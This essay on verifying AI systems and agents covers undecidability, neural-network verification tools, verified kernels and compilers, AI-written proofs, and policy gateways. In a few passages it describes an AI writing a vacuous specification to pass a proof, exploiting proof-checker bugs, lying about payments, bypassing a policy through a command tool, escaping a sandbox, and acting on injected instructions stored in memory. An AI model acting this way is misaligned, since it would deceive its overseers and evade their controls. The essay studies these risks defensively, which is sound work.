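They also claim that once an autonomous system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too, but this is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. One counterexample is the agent that runs one step of a program M for each bill and overspends if M stops. It halts on every finite series of bills, but no algorithm can determine for every M whether the agent keeps to its cap. The neural network example works because its inputs have a fixed length.

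Language models raise a related problem. Each call to a model halts, since the software cuts it off after a set number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but an agent calls the model in a loop that may have no limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the whole run after a fixed number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour decidable, because every specification for it is then bounded. However, if a company restarts the agent every morning with the previous day's notes, the restarts form another loop, which the counter does not limit.

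They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the agent regardless of its objective. The penalty makes stopping the best choice only for an agent that maximises the resulting score, which a trained agent might not do.

Melo and colleagues accept that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

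### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with tables that record which relations hold between them. Given one structure and one sentence of first-order logic, a computer can check whether the sentence is true in that structure by going through the objects. But Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

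The proof translates each program M into a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M ending in a halt. The objects represent moments in time and positions in memory, and the relations record what M is doing at each moment and what each position contains. If M halts, its run gives a finite structure in which φ is true. If M runs forever, φ is false in every finite structure, so "not φ" is true in all of them. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem, because one could run M while checking the list for "not φ".

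Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that restricting AI to finite machines only moves the difficulty. He grants that an exhaustive search can certify any one fixed structure, but argues that a guarantee for a self-modifying AI must hold for whichever finite configuration the AI turns itself into next.

The concession covers more than he suggests. A deployed machine is a single structure. If an agent rewrites its own program on hardware with a fixed amount of memory, each later version is another state of that memory, so one search through the machine's states checks them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters if the agent can keep adding memory without limit, or if somebody wants a general method for deciding whether any given specification holds on machines of every size. Even then, particular specifications can have proofs. For example, the induction for the payment cap works on every machine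 with enough memory for the counter.

### Why decidable questions can be infeasible

A verifier can check a finite computer that takes no input using roughly twice that computer's memory. A computer with m bits of memory and no input has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't misbehaved within 2ᵐ steps, it is repeating itself and never will. The verifier can therefore simulate the computer and count the steps. Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on, but this is wrong for memory.

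The main obstacle is time. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for a tractable number of states, such as 2⁸⁰, rather than 2 to the power of a million. One computer checking a billion states per second would take about 38 million years to go through 2⁸⁰ states, though a million such computers could do it in about 38 years.

Trying every input is also impractical. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 one-byte values, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts.

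Gumbau Mezquita gives chess as an example. It has around 10⁴⁴ positions, so a program could in principle solve it by working backwards from the final ones, but no computer could visit them all. Some claims about chess can still be proved for every position without a search. A bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, because every bishop's move keeps it on the same colour.

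He also writes that even a single fixed structure can be "PSPACE-hard" to check, which puts it among problems that probably take exponential time. But PSPACE-hardness describes how the required computation grows over a family of ever larger problems, and a single machine belongs to more than one such family. Its structure may make it easy to verify, so the practical question is whether trained neural networks have structure that a verifier can use.

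### A network with two units

Most research on this question concerns networks made of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs 0.

Suppose a network reads the amount x of an invoice, between 0 and 1,000 units, and proposes a payment y. It has two ReLU units, h₁ and h₂:

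- h₁ = max(0, x − 300)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 600)
- y = 300 + 2h₁ − 3h₂

To find out whether the network ever proposes more than 1,000 units, one can consider each combination of active and inactive units:

| h₁ | h₂ | Invoice amount | Payment | Largest payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inactive | inactive | 0 to 300 | 300 | 300 |
| active | inactive | 300 to 600 | 2x − 300 | 900 |
| active | active | 600 to 1,000 | 1,500 − x | 900 |
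| inactive | active | impossible | | |

Within each row the payment is a linear function of the invoice, so its largest value lies at one end of the range. The proposed payment therefore never exceeds 900 units. The proof covers every number between 0 and 1,000, including fractions, which testing could not do.

With more inputs, each row becomes a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. But the number of rows doubles with every unit. Each network in one well-known family, used to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ rows.

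### Why verifying networks is NP-complete

There is probably no method that always avoids this explosion. As Agarwal notes, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range makes the network violate a specification written as linear inequalities. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it. But finding such an input is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time (P ≠ NP).

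One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can encode it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 if the values violate this condition and 0 if they satisfy it. The network has one unit for each condition and adds their outputs. It must also rule out values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x it adds x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total can reach 0 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always determine whether the output stays above 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

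NP-completeness concerns the worst case. A network trained to recognise traffic signs isn't designed to encode a difficult logic puzzle, and one has to try verifying it to find out how hard that is.

### How the tools avoid most of the cases

The fastest tools first try to prove the specification without splitting it into cases. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. In the example, h₁ is between 0 and 700 and h₂ is between 0 and 400, so the payment is at most 300 + 2 × 700 − 3 × 0 = 1,700. This bound is correct but too high to be useful, because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs only when the invoice is 1,000, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only when the invoice is at most 600.

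Linear bound propagation does better by keeping track of x. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most 0.7x, and h₂ is at least s(x − 600) for any slope s between 0 and 1. The payment is therefore at most

300 + 1.4x − 3s(x − 600).

If s is 7/15, the terms containing x cancel and the bound is 1,140. That is much closer to the true maximum of 900, but still above 1,000.

The tool then splits on one unit. If h₂ is inactive, x is at most 600, so h₁ is at most 0.5x and the payment is at most 300 + x, which is at most 900. If h₂ is active, x is at least 600, so h₁ must be active too and the payment is 1,500 − x, which is again at most 900. One split completes this proof, but when more are needed, the tool can keep splitting until it has settled whether each unit is active, so with enough time it always reaches an answer.

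This method, called branch and bound, works best when the specification covers a small range of inputs. For invoices between 650 and 750, both units in the example are always active, so no split is needed. Even a large network can be easy to verify if the range of inputs is so small that few units switch between active and inactive.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool had to prove that the network met the specification or find an input that violated it. The main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks.

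The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 and finding violations of the other 1,182. It uses optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, as in the example, and runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The networks and specifications varied widely:

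| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All inputs in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
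| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

Almost a third of the problems concerned the tiny sentence classifiers and only 18 concerned VGG-16, so the 94 percent figure doesn't mean that tools can verify 94 percent of networks. Most of the image specifications cover a small neighbourhood of one picture, so verifying them guarantees nothing about pictures outside it. The aircraft specifications cover much larger ranges, but those networks have only five inputs.

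Even image classifiers trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to verify. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such classifiers and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 specifications. It ran out of time on about 5 percent of them overall, and on 14 percent for one network. Training for verifiability also seems to reduce accuracy. One of the networks labels 57 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 percent that the label stays correct under every change of up to 8/255.

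The tools can give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues report that 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers include networks that encode 3-SAT problems with known answers, partly to catch such mistakes.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, so a network may satisfy its specification in exact arithmetic and narrowly violate it when it runs. The earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a specification while another submitted an acceptable counterexample. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026 but acknowledge that they can't remove the problem completely.

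A long-term goal is for verification tools to output a proof whenever they report that a specification holds. Users could then trust a small proof checker instead of an entire verification tool.

### What complexity theory says about transformers

Current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Suppose a transformer accepts exactly those texts that would make an agent break its specification. Proving the agent safe then means proving that the transformer accepts nothing. How hard this is depends on what one assumes about precision and length:

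| Precision and length | Can an algorithm always tell whether the transformer accepts any text? |
| --- | --- |
| Exact arithmetic, texts of any length | No |
| Precision that grows slowly with the text, texts of any length | No |
| Fixed precision, texts of any length | Yes, but the time can be doubly exponential |
| Fixed precision, texts up to a fixed length | Yes, by trying every text |
| Fixed precision, with a context that grows as the model writes | No |

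*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for encoders with exact arithmetic and for those whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The paper also shows that the problem is decidable in nondeterministic exponential time for encoders with fixed precision and periodic position markers.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a different model, in which each position can be restricted to looking only backwards or only forwards. They prove that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can always answer it in less than doubly exponential time. Their proof uses transformers that recognise counting, such as a small one that accepts only texts listing every four-digit binary number from 0000 to 1111 in order. They build on this to construct transformers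 whose shortest accepted text has a length doubly exponential in the size of the transformer's description.

Short tests would never reveal that such a transformer accepts any text. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler case, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts only texts of at least 2ᵖ symbols. With 16 bits, the minimum is 65,536 symbols.

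A deployed model has a maximum context length, so the question about a single call is decidable. Agarwal therefore says that only the NP-hardness result applies to such models. An agent that writes notes to itself can be more powerful. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any program if its context is long enough. The context has to grow with the memory the program uses, but not with its running time. If the context has a fixed maximum, the agent is again a finite machine, with an enormous number of states.

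These are all worst-case results. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls it a central challenge to relate such results to the behaviour of trained models.

### Proofs about small transformers

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many. Attention also makes transformers harder to verify than networks that use only ReLU units, because it multiplies values that both depend on the input. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible.

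When a language model is too large to verify, one option is to verify only a small network that classifies its output, as with the sentence classifiers. A large model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies them, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network, so it doesn't apply to a paraphrase that the large model maps to numbers outside the verified box.

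*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model keeps the same prediction for the next token when the numbers that represent a short prompt change slightly. Within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54 percent of the 50 samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. Doubling the estimated error, instead of multiplying it by 1.5, removed all the wrong certificates that the researchers had found and reduced the share certified to 40 percent. Since they chose that multiplier by experiment, the result is strong evidence but not a proof. A neighbourhood this small also probably contains no other text, so a certificate is little evidence of what the model would do with a differently worded prompt.

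Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looks for the part of a transformer that performs one task and uses a solver to check claims about it. In small models, this works for closing quotation marks and choosing the right type of bracket. At the scale of GPT-2, Somani first had to change the model, partly by replacing some of its attention heads with short programs. The quotation-mark task then needed only three connections, while the bracket task needed all 144 attention heads. Somani says the verification applies to the altered model, not the original.

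A third approach uses people's understanding of a network to shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact-proofs method, in which researchers turn an explanation of how a model works into a program that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation gives a bound nearly as high with much less computation. If the explanation is wrong, the bound still holds but may be far below the model's real accuracy.

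Researchers have obtained useful guarantees in this way for small transformers that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to doing the same for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. AI may remove that obstacle, since it now proves a lot of mathematics, but a person or an AI still has to discover why the network works.

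### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal describes a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. A verifier can have any two of these properties. An exact solver is sound and complete but sometimes takes exponential time. Bound propagation without splitting is sound and fast but fails to certify some safe networks. A verifier that approves every network is fast and never rejects a safe one, but it is unsound.

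For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal gives a second argument, which is supposed to hold even if P = NP. A fast verifier can query a system on only a limited number of inputs. Some unsafe system will give the same answers on those inputs as a safe one, so a sound verifier has to reject both.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has one parameter, θ. It outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those values, so a verifier that queries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

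But a verifier that reads the parameter θ can check whether it is at most 0.05. This check is sound, complete and extremely fast. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself as input, so the verifier is allowed to read the parameter. Even a verifier restricted to queries does well if it knows the specification. It can query the input 0.05, and the answer is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the only aligned system it would fail to certify is the one with θ equal to 0.05. To get a larger gap, Agarwal moves the boundary for alignment after the verifier has chosen its queries.

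The query-counting argument can't apply to verifiers that read a network's weights. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could use the weights to decide whether any given ReLU network meets a linear specification. Ruling out such an algorithm would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which counting queries doesn't do. The argument does apply to an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies.

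Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness. Interval bound propagation certified a network with 32 hidden units on up to 49 percent of the region where its output was supposed to be at least 0.5. For the whole region, the guaranteed minimum was only 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second argument predicts. A more likely cause is that interval bounds are loose, like the bound of 1,700 for a payment that never exceeds 900. Agarwal didn't try splitting the region or using an exact solver, although such solvers routinely handle larger networks.

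The trilemma also concerns verifiers that must handle every network of a general type, but developers can choose a narrower type. The competition includes "two-level lattice" networks, whose special structure permits fast exact verification. An output check can enforce the payment cap without any analysis of the network.

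## Software and agents that have been verified

Verified pieces of ordinary software are much larger than verified neural networks, because programmers can choose code that can be proved correct and write down why each step is correct. Rice's theorem still applies to every tool that checks programs, so each method involves a trade-off.

### Writing the program and the proof together

The oldest method, which Robert Floyd described in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969, attaches logical claims to points in the code. A precondition states what must hold when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition states what must hold when it finishes. A loop invariant is a claim that holds before a loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. A tool turns these claims into formulas. If all the formulas are true, any run of the code that starts with the precondition satisfied and finishes will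 satisfy the postcondition.

A true claim can be too weak to serve as an invariant. The payment agent's specification is that today's payments add up to at most 1,000 units. Suppose they add up to 900. The specification would still hold if the counter read 0, and the code would then approve another 1,000 units. The programmer has to add the claim that the counter equals the sum of today's payments. If both claims hold before any step, both hold after it, so the proof works.

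No algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every correct program. The programming language Dafny uses an automatic solver to prove the formulas, but according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often still have to supply loop invariants and "decreases clauses". A decreases clause shows that a loop ends by naming a quantity that shrinks on each pass. The solver may also fail to prove a true formula, and Dafny then rejects a correct program until somebody adds a hint.

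Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq require every function that appears in a proof to halt on all inputs. Without this rule, a programmer could define f(n) as f(n) + 1, subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is easily shown to halt, because each step replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, so the second number keeps shrinking. If a function halts for a subtler reason, the programmer has to prove that it does.

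By a diagonal argument, any language in which every program halts leaves out some functions that always-halting programs in other languages can compute. Programmers rarely need these functions because they take so long to compute. A more practical difficulty is that an agent is supposed to keep running. The usual solution is to write one step of the agent as a function that halts, and have a simple loop outside the proof call it repeatedly.

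Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, needs no annotations. It runs the program on ranges of values instead of single values, much as interval bounds do for neural networks. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop adds 7 as long as x is below 1,000. The tool starts with a range for x that covers all whole numbers from 0 upwards, then uses the loop's condition to narrow it, without following all 143 passes. A pass begins only if x is at most 999, so x never exceeds 1,006.

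In fact x stops at 1,001. If the specification allows at most 1,001, the tool raises a false alarm. False alarms are the drawback of a tool that always gives an answer without help, but designers can reduce their number by tailoring the tool to one kind of program. In 2003 a tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero, and it raised no false alarms.

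George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code in 1996 for people who want to run programs they did not write. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it meets the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof either fails the check or still shows that the altered program is safe. The supplier has the hard task of constructing the proof, and the recipient rejects even safe programs if they arrive without one.

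### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers completed the first proof in 2009. According to their article *seL4*, the kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the effort at roughly two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it.

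The main theorem about the seL4 kernel is that its C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel permits. According to the seL4 website, this also rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and memory leaks. Later proofs cover integrity and confidentiality, but not on every type of processor.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. The proof takes for granted that the hardware works, that the hand-written assembly code is correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. It also assumes that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so one program might still learn a secret from how long another takes. The compiler is no longer on the list for some processors, because an automatic tool compares the compiled code with the C code.

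This kind of guarantee is useful for an output check. If the check and the component that proposes payments run as separate programs on seL4 and share no memory that the component can write to, the component cannot change the counter, whatever code it runs.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote in Rocq. If it compiles a program without reporting an error, and the C language defines what that program does, the compiled code does only what the original program was allowed to do. Mistakes in the original program remain. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the development at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and Dafny's article says that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. The guarantee depends on CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, and on the unverified assembler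 and linker that produce the executable.

### Errors found later

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues reported on Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its verified optimisation passes.

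They did find errors in the parts around those passes. Some were in the unverified front end of an early version. Another was in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which was part of the trusted base. The description left out the limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler sometimes produced instructions that do not exist, even though the proof was correct for the processor as described.

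In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent was told to attack the code after its proofs and documentation were removed to hide that it was verified. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. But it had found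 a way to crash the program through the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found that a malicious program could make Lean accept a proof of any statement. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the program has to run in the same process as the checker, and the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

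Later that month, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a number. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes how the disproof exploited another flaw. An independently written checker also accepted the disproof. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, submitted a fix on the day another programmer reported the flaw.

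The trusted base can also grow without the reader noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that exploits a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code for that operation. The proof used an option that trusts the compiler's results, so Lean's small checker was not at fault. Anyone can find out that the option was used by having Lean list the proof's axioms.

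### How AI has changed the cost

Twenty person-years for about 9,000 lines of code is far too expensive for most software. Language models have recently reduced the human labour required by a great deal. In a September 2025 benchmark for "vericoding", models had to write both a program and a proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contained 12,504 specifications, and the best success rates were 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for the language Rust), and 27 percent in Lean.

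The results do not show how much of the difference comes from the languages, because the specifications also differed. *AlgoVeri* (2026) therefore uses classical algorithms with matching requirements in all three languages. It attributes the difficulty in Dafny and Verus mainly to writing annotations the tool will accept, and in Lean to finding the proof itself.

Both benchmarks consist of small problems. In early 2026, verification still lagged far behind ordinary programming. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but nobody proved the compiler correct.

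By autumn, AI-written proofs covered whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel from MIT that its developers had not designed for verification. Claude Code wrote most of the proof, while the two researchers planned it and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Since xv6 is close to seL4 in size, the two projects give a rough idea of the change:

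| | seL4 | xv6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembler | 6,657 lines of C and assembler |
| First full proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Start-up code | Assumed correct | Verified |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Secrets do not leak between programs | Proved later, except for timing | Not proved |

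The xv6 proof is much longer per line of code, partly because it models the hardware in far more detail. One of its theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages. This is a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ran the system to confirm that it does print something.

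The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the widely used formal description of the RISC-V processor, which was part of the trusted base. Any proof that relied on that description would have been about a slightly different processor.

The longest set of proofs comes from a project by Anthropic and a company called Theorem, which verified code from 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total in the title. The project avoids writing specifications by hand. Many libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random bytes to the library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

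1. Compile the library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Generate the theorem that this program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Let Claude write a proof, and let Rocq check it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, let it repair the library and prove the theorem for the new version.

Claude's proofs, typically 600,000 lines each, cover every input below the size limit. The number of such inputs has about 160 million digits. The project handled 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. It penalised repairs to keep Claude from simply rewriting a program until it could no longer crash.

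Those proofs are about RISC-V, which few personal computers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the most common type of processor in PCs.

Google DeepMind's agents verified security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the compiled code. Among other things, the agents proved that somebody who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The result depends on 26,000 trusted lines, which specify the security properties and describe the processor. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, side channels or key generation.

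AI saves the most human work when one specification covers many tasks. In *lf-lean*, a project by the company Theorem, models translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. The same definition of a correct translation applied to every statement, so people had to write it only once. The project took about two person-days of human work, while Theorem estimated that translating by hand would take 2.75 person-years.

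### Who wrote the proof and who wrote the specification

Nobody has read 180 million lines of proof, but that isn't necessary if the proof checker is sound. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, whether they come from an honest expert or a deceptive AI. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use two commercial AI systems to prove cryptographic code correct without having to trust either.

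The checker then has to withstand authors who look for flaws in it. After the false Collatz proof, de Moura commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". These flaws are dangerous, but a single repair can fix them for everyone, and the proofs can then be checked again, which isn't possible when the specification is wrong.

People have to judge whether a specification matches what they want, because there is nothing formal to check it against. Suppose an AI writes the payment agent, its specification and its proof. It specifies that the spending counter never exceeds 1,000, but writes code that never updates the counter. The counter stays at 0, so the proof is valid and Lean accepts it, but the agent can spend without limit.

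Some errors in a statement become apparent when someone tries to prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Any attempt to prove this version will fail, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Statements that are too weak cause more trouble, because they are easier to prove than the intended ones. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did so, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked it could easily have assumed this.

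Lim and colleagues show how the same thing happens with fuzz harnesses. In their constructed example, a library has a function that reads the next part of a file, and the harness opens a file, reads once and closes it. One can prove that this harness never crashes. But the function compares each request with the size of the whole file instead of the part that is left. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, the function reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof and the processor model are correct, but the proof misses this security hole because the specification covers only one way of using the library.

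Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions and can carry out any permitted sequence of calls. A proof about that harness covers every program that uses the library properly. Such proofs are harder because the sequences can be long and the library's state persists between calls. The team has published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

Software can catch the crudest cases. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for missing postconditions, trivially true postconditions, and commands that skip the proof. These checks would probably miss the counter that never changes, since "the counter is at most 1,000" looks like a sensible requirement. Another test is to check programs known to be bad against the specification. An agent that pays 1,001 units and leaves its counter at 0 would pass, which shows that something is wrong with the specification.

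Several projects therefore leave proofs to AI and specifications to people. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents could propose changes to a specification, but a person had to approve each change before the agents could use it. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) likewise concludes that the human reviewer's remaining task is to check that the theorems express what was intended.

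Checking the definitions behind a formal statement can be a large task. The statement of one recently verified theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A formal statement of an agent's spending cap is much easier to read.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 corrections to the code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who discuss the case in *The proof is in the spec*, regard the bugs as real and the method as valuable, but say it does not yet settle whether the code is correct. The model also wrote the formal description, and a proof about that description applies to the toolkit only if the two match.

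### Agents behind a verified policy check

An agent built on a language model acts through tools, such as a function that transfers money. The model writes a request, called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can first run the request through a policy check, an output check whose rules the company can change.

Amazon's Cedar is a language for such rules. A request names who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to, along with further facts called the context. The payment agent's rule could read:

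```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.amount >= 0 &&
       context.paidToday + context.amount <= 1000 };
```

Cedar has no loops, so every decision ends. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and a single "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. Amazon's developers have proved both facts in Lean, for every set of rules and every request.

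Even with these proofs, the wording of a rule matters. A company might instead permit all transfers and forbid those that would take the total above 1,000. This policy gives the same results as the "permit" rule above unless the evaluation of a rule fails, in which case Cedar ignores that rule. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so if the agent has already paid 1 unit and asks to transfer 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number Cedar can hold, the addition fails. Cedar then refuses the transfer if it ignores the "permit" rule above, but allows it if it ignores the "forbid" rule. Cedar follows its specification in both cases, and the error is in the company's policy.

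The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, while customers use a faster version written in Rust. Amazon compares the two on about 100 million random tests every night, and releases a new version only when the tests and proofs are up to date. The tests are strong evidence that the Rust version agrees with the model, but nobody has proved that it does.

The payment agent's gateway carries out a transfer only if the policy permits the request as the gateway describes it. This conclusion depends on the Rust version matching the model, the gateway submitting every transfer, and the context containing the true total.

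The model can still do anything the policy permits, such as wasting the day's 1,000 units. It can also tell its user that it has paid a bill when it hasn't, because the policy applies only to tool calls. If it also has a tool that runs arbitrary commands, it might use that tool to reach the bank, and a rule about the action "transfer" would not apply. The company would have to block that route separately, for example by running the commands on a computer with no access to the bank.

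The xv6 proof includes a guarantee of this second kind for a sandbox in which a user can run any program, verified or not. The program can print anything, but it cannot damage the kernel or change any files except those passed to it already open. After a restart, the system again behaves as specified. The theorem would also hold for a program written by an AI to escape the sandbox, as long as the processor matches the description used in the proof.

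Policies can also restrict what influences an agent. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may store web page text containing an attacker's instructions and follow them weeks later. The system in *PerMIT* (2026) separates such text from notes that the user has endorsed. Its main theorem, which Lean has checked for a single user, shows that changing this text does not change the agent's operations or replies. The theorem covers a simplified interpreter, and a supplement lists ten differences between it and the full design. Lean has not checked the version in which many users share their judgements about what to trust.

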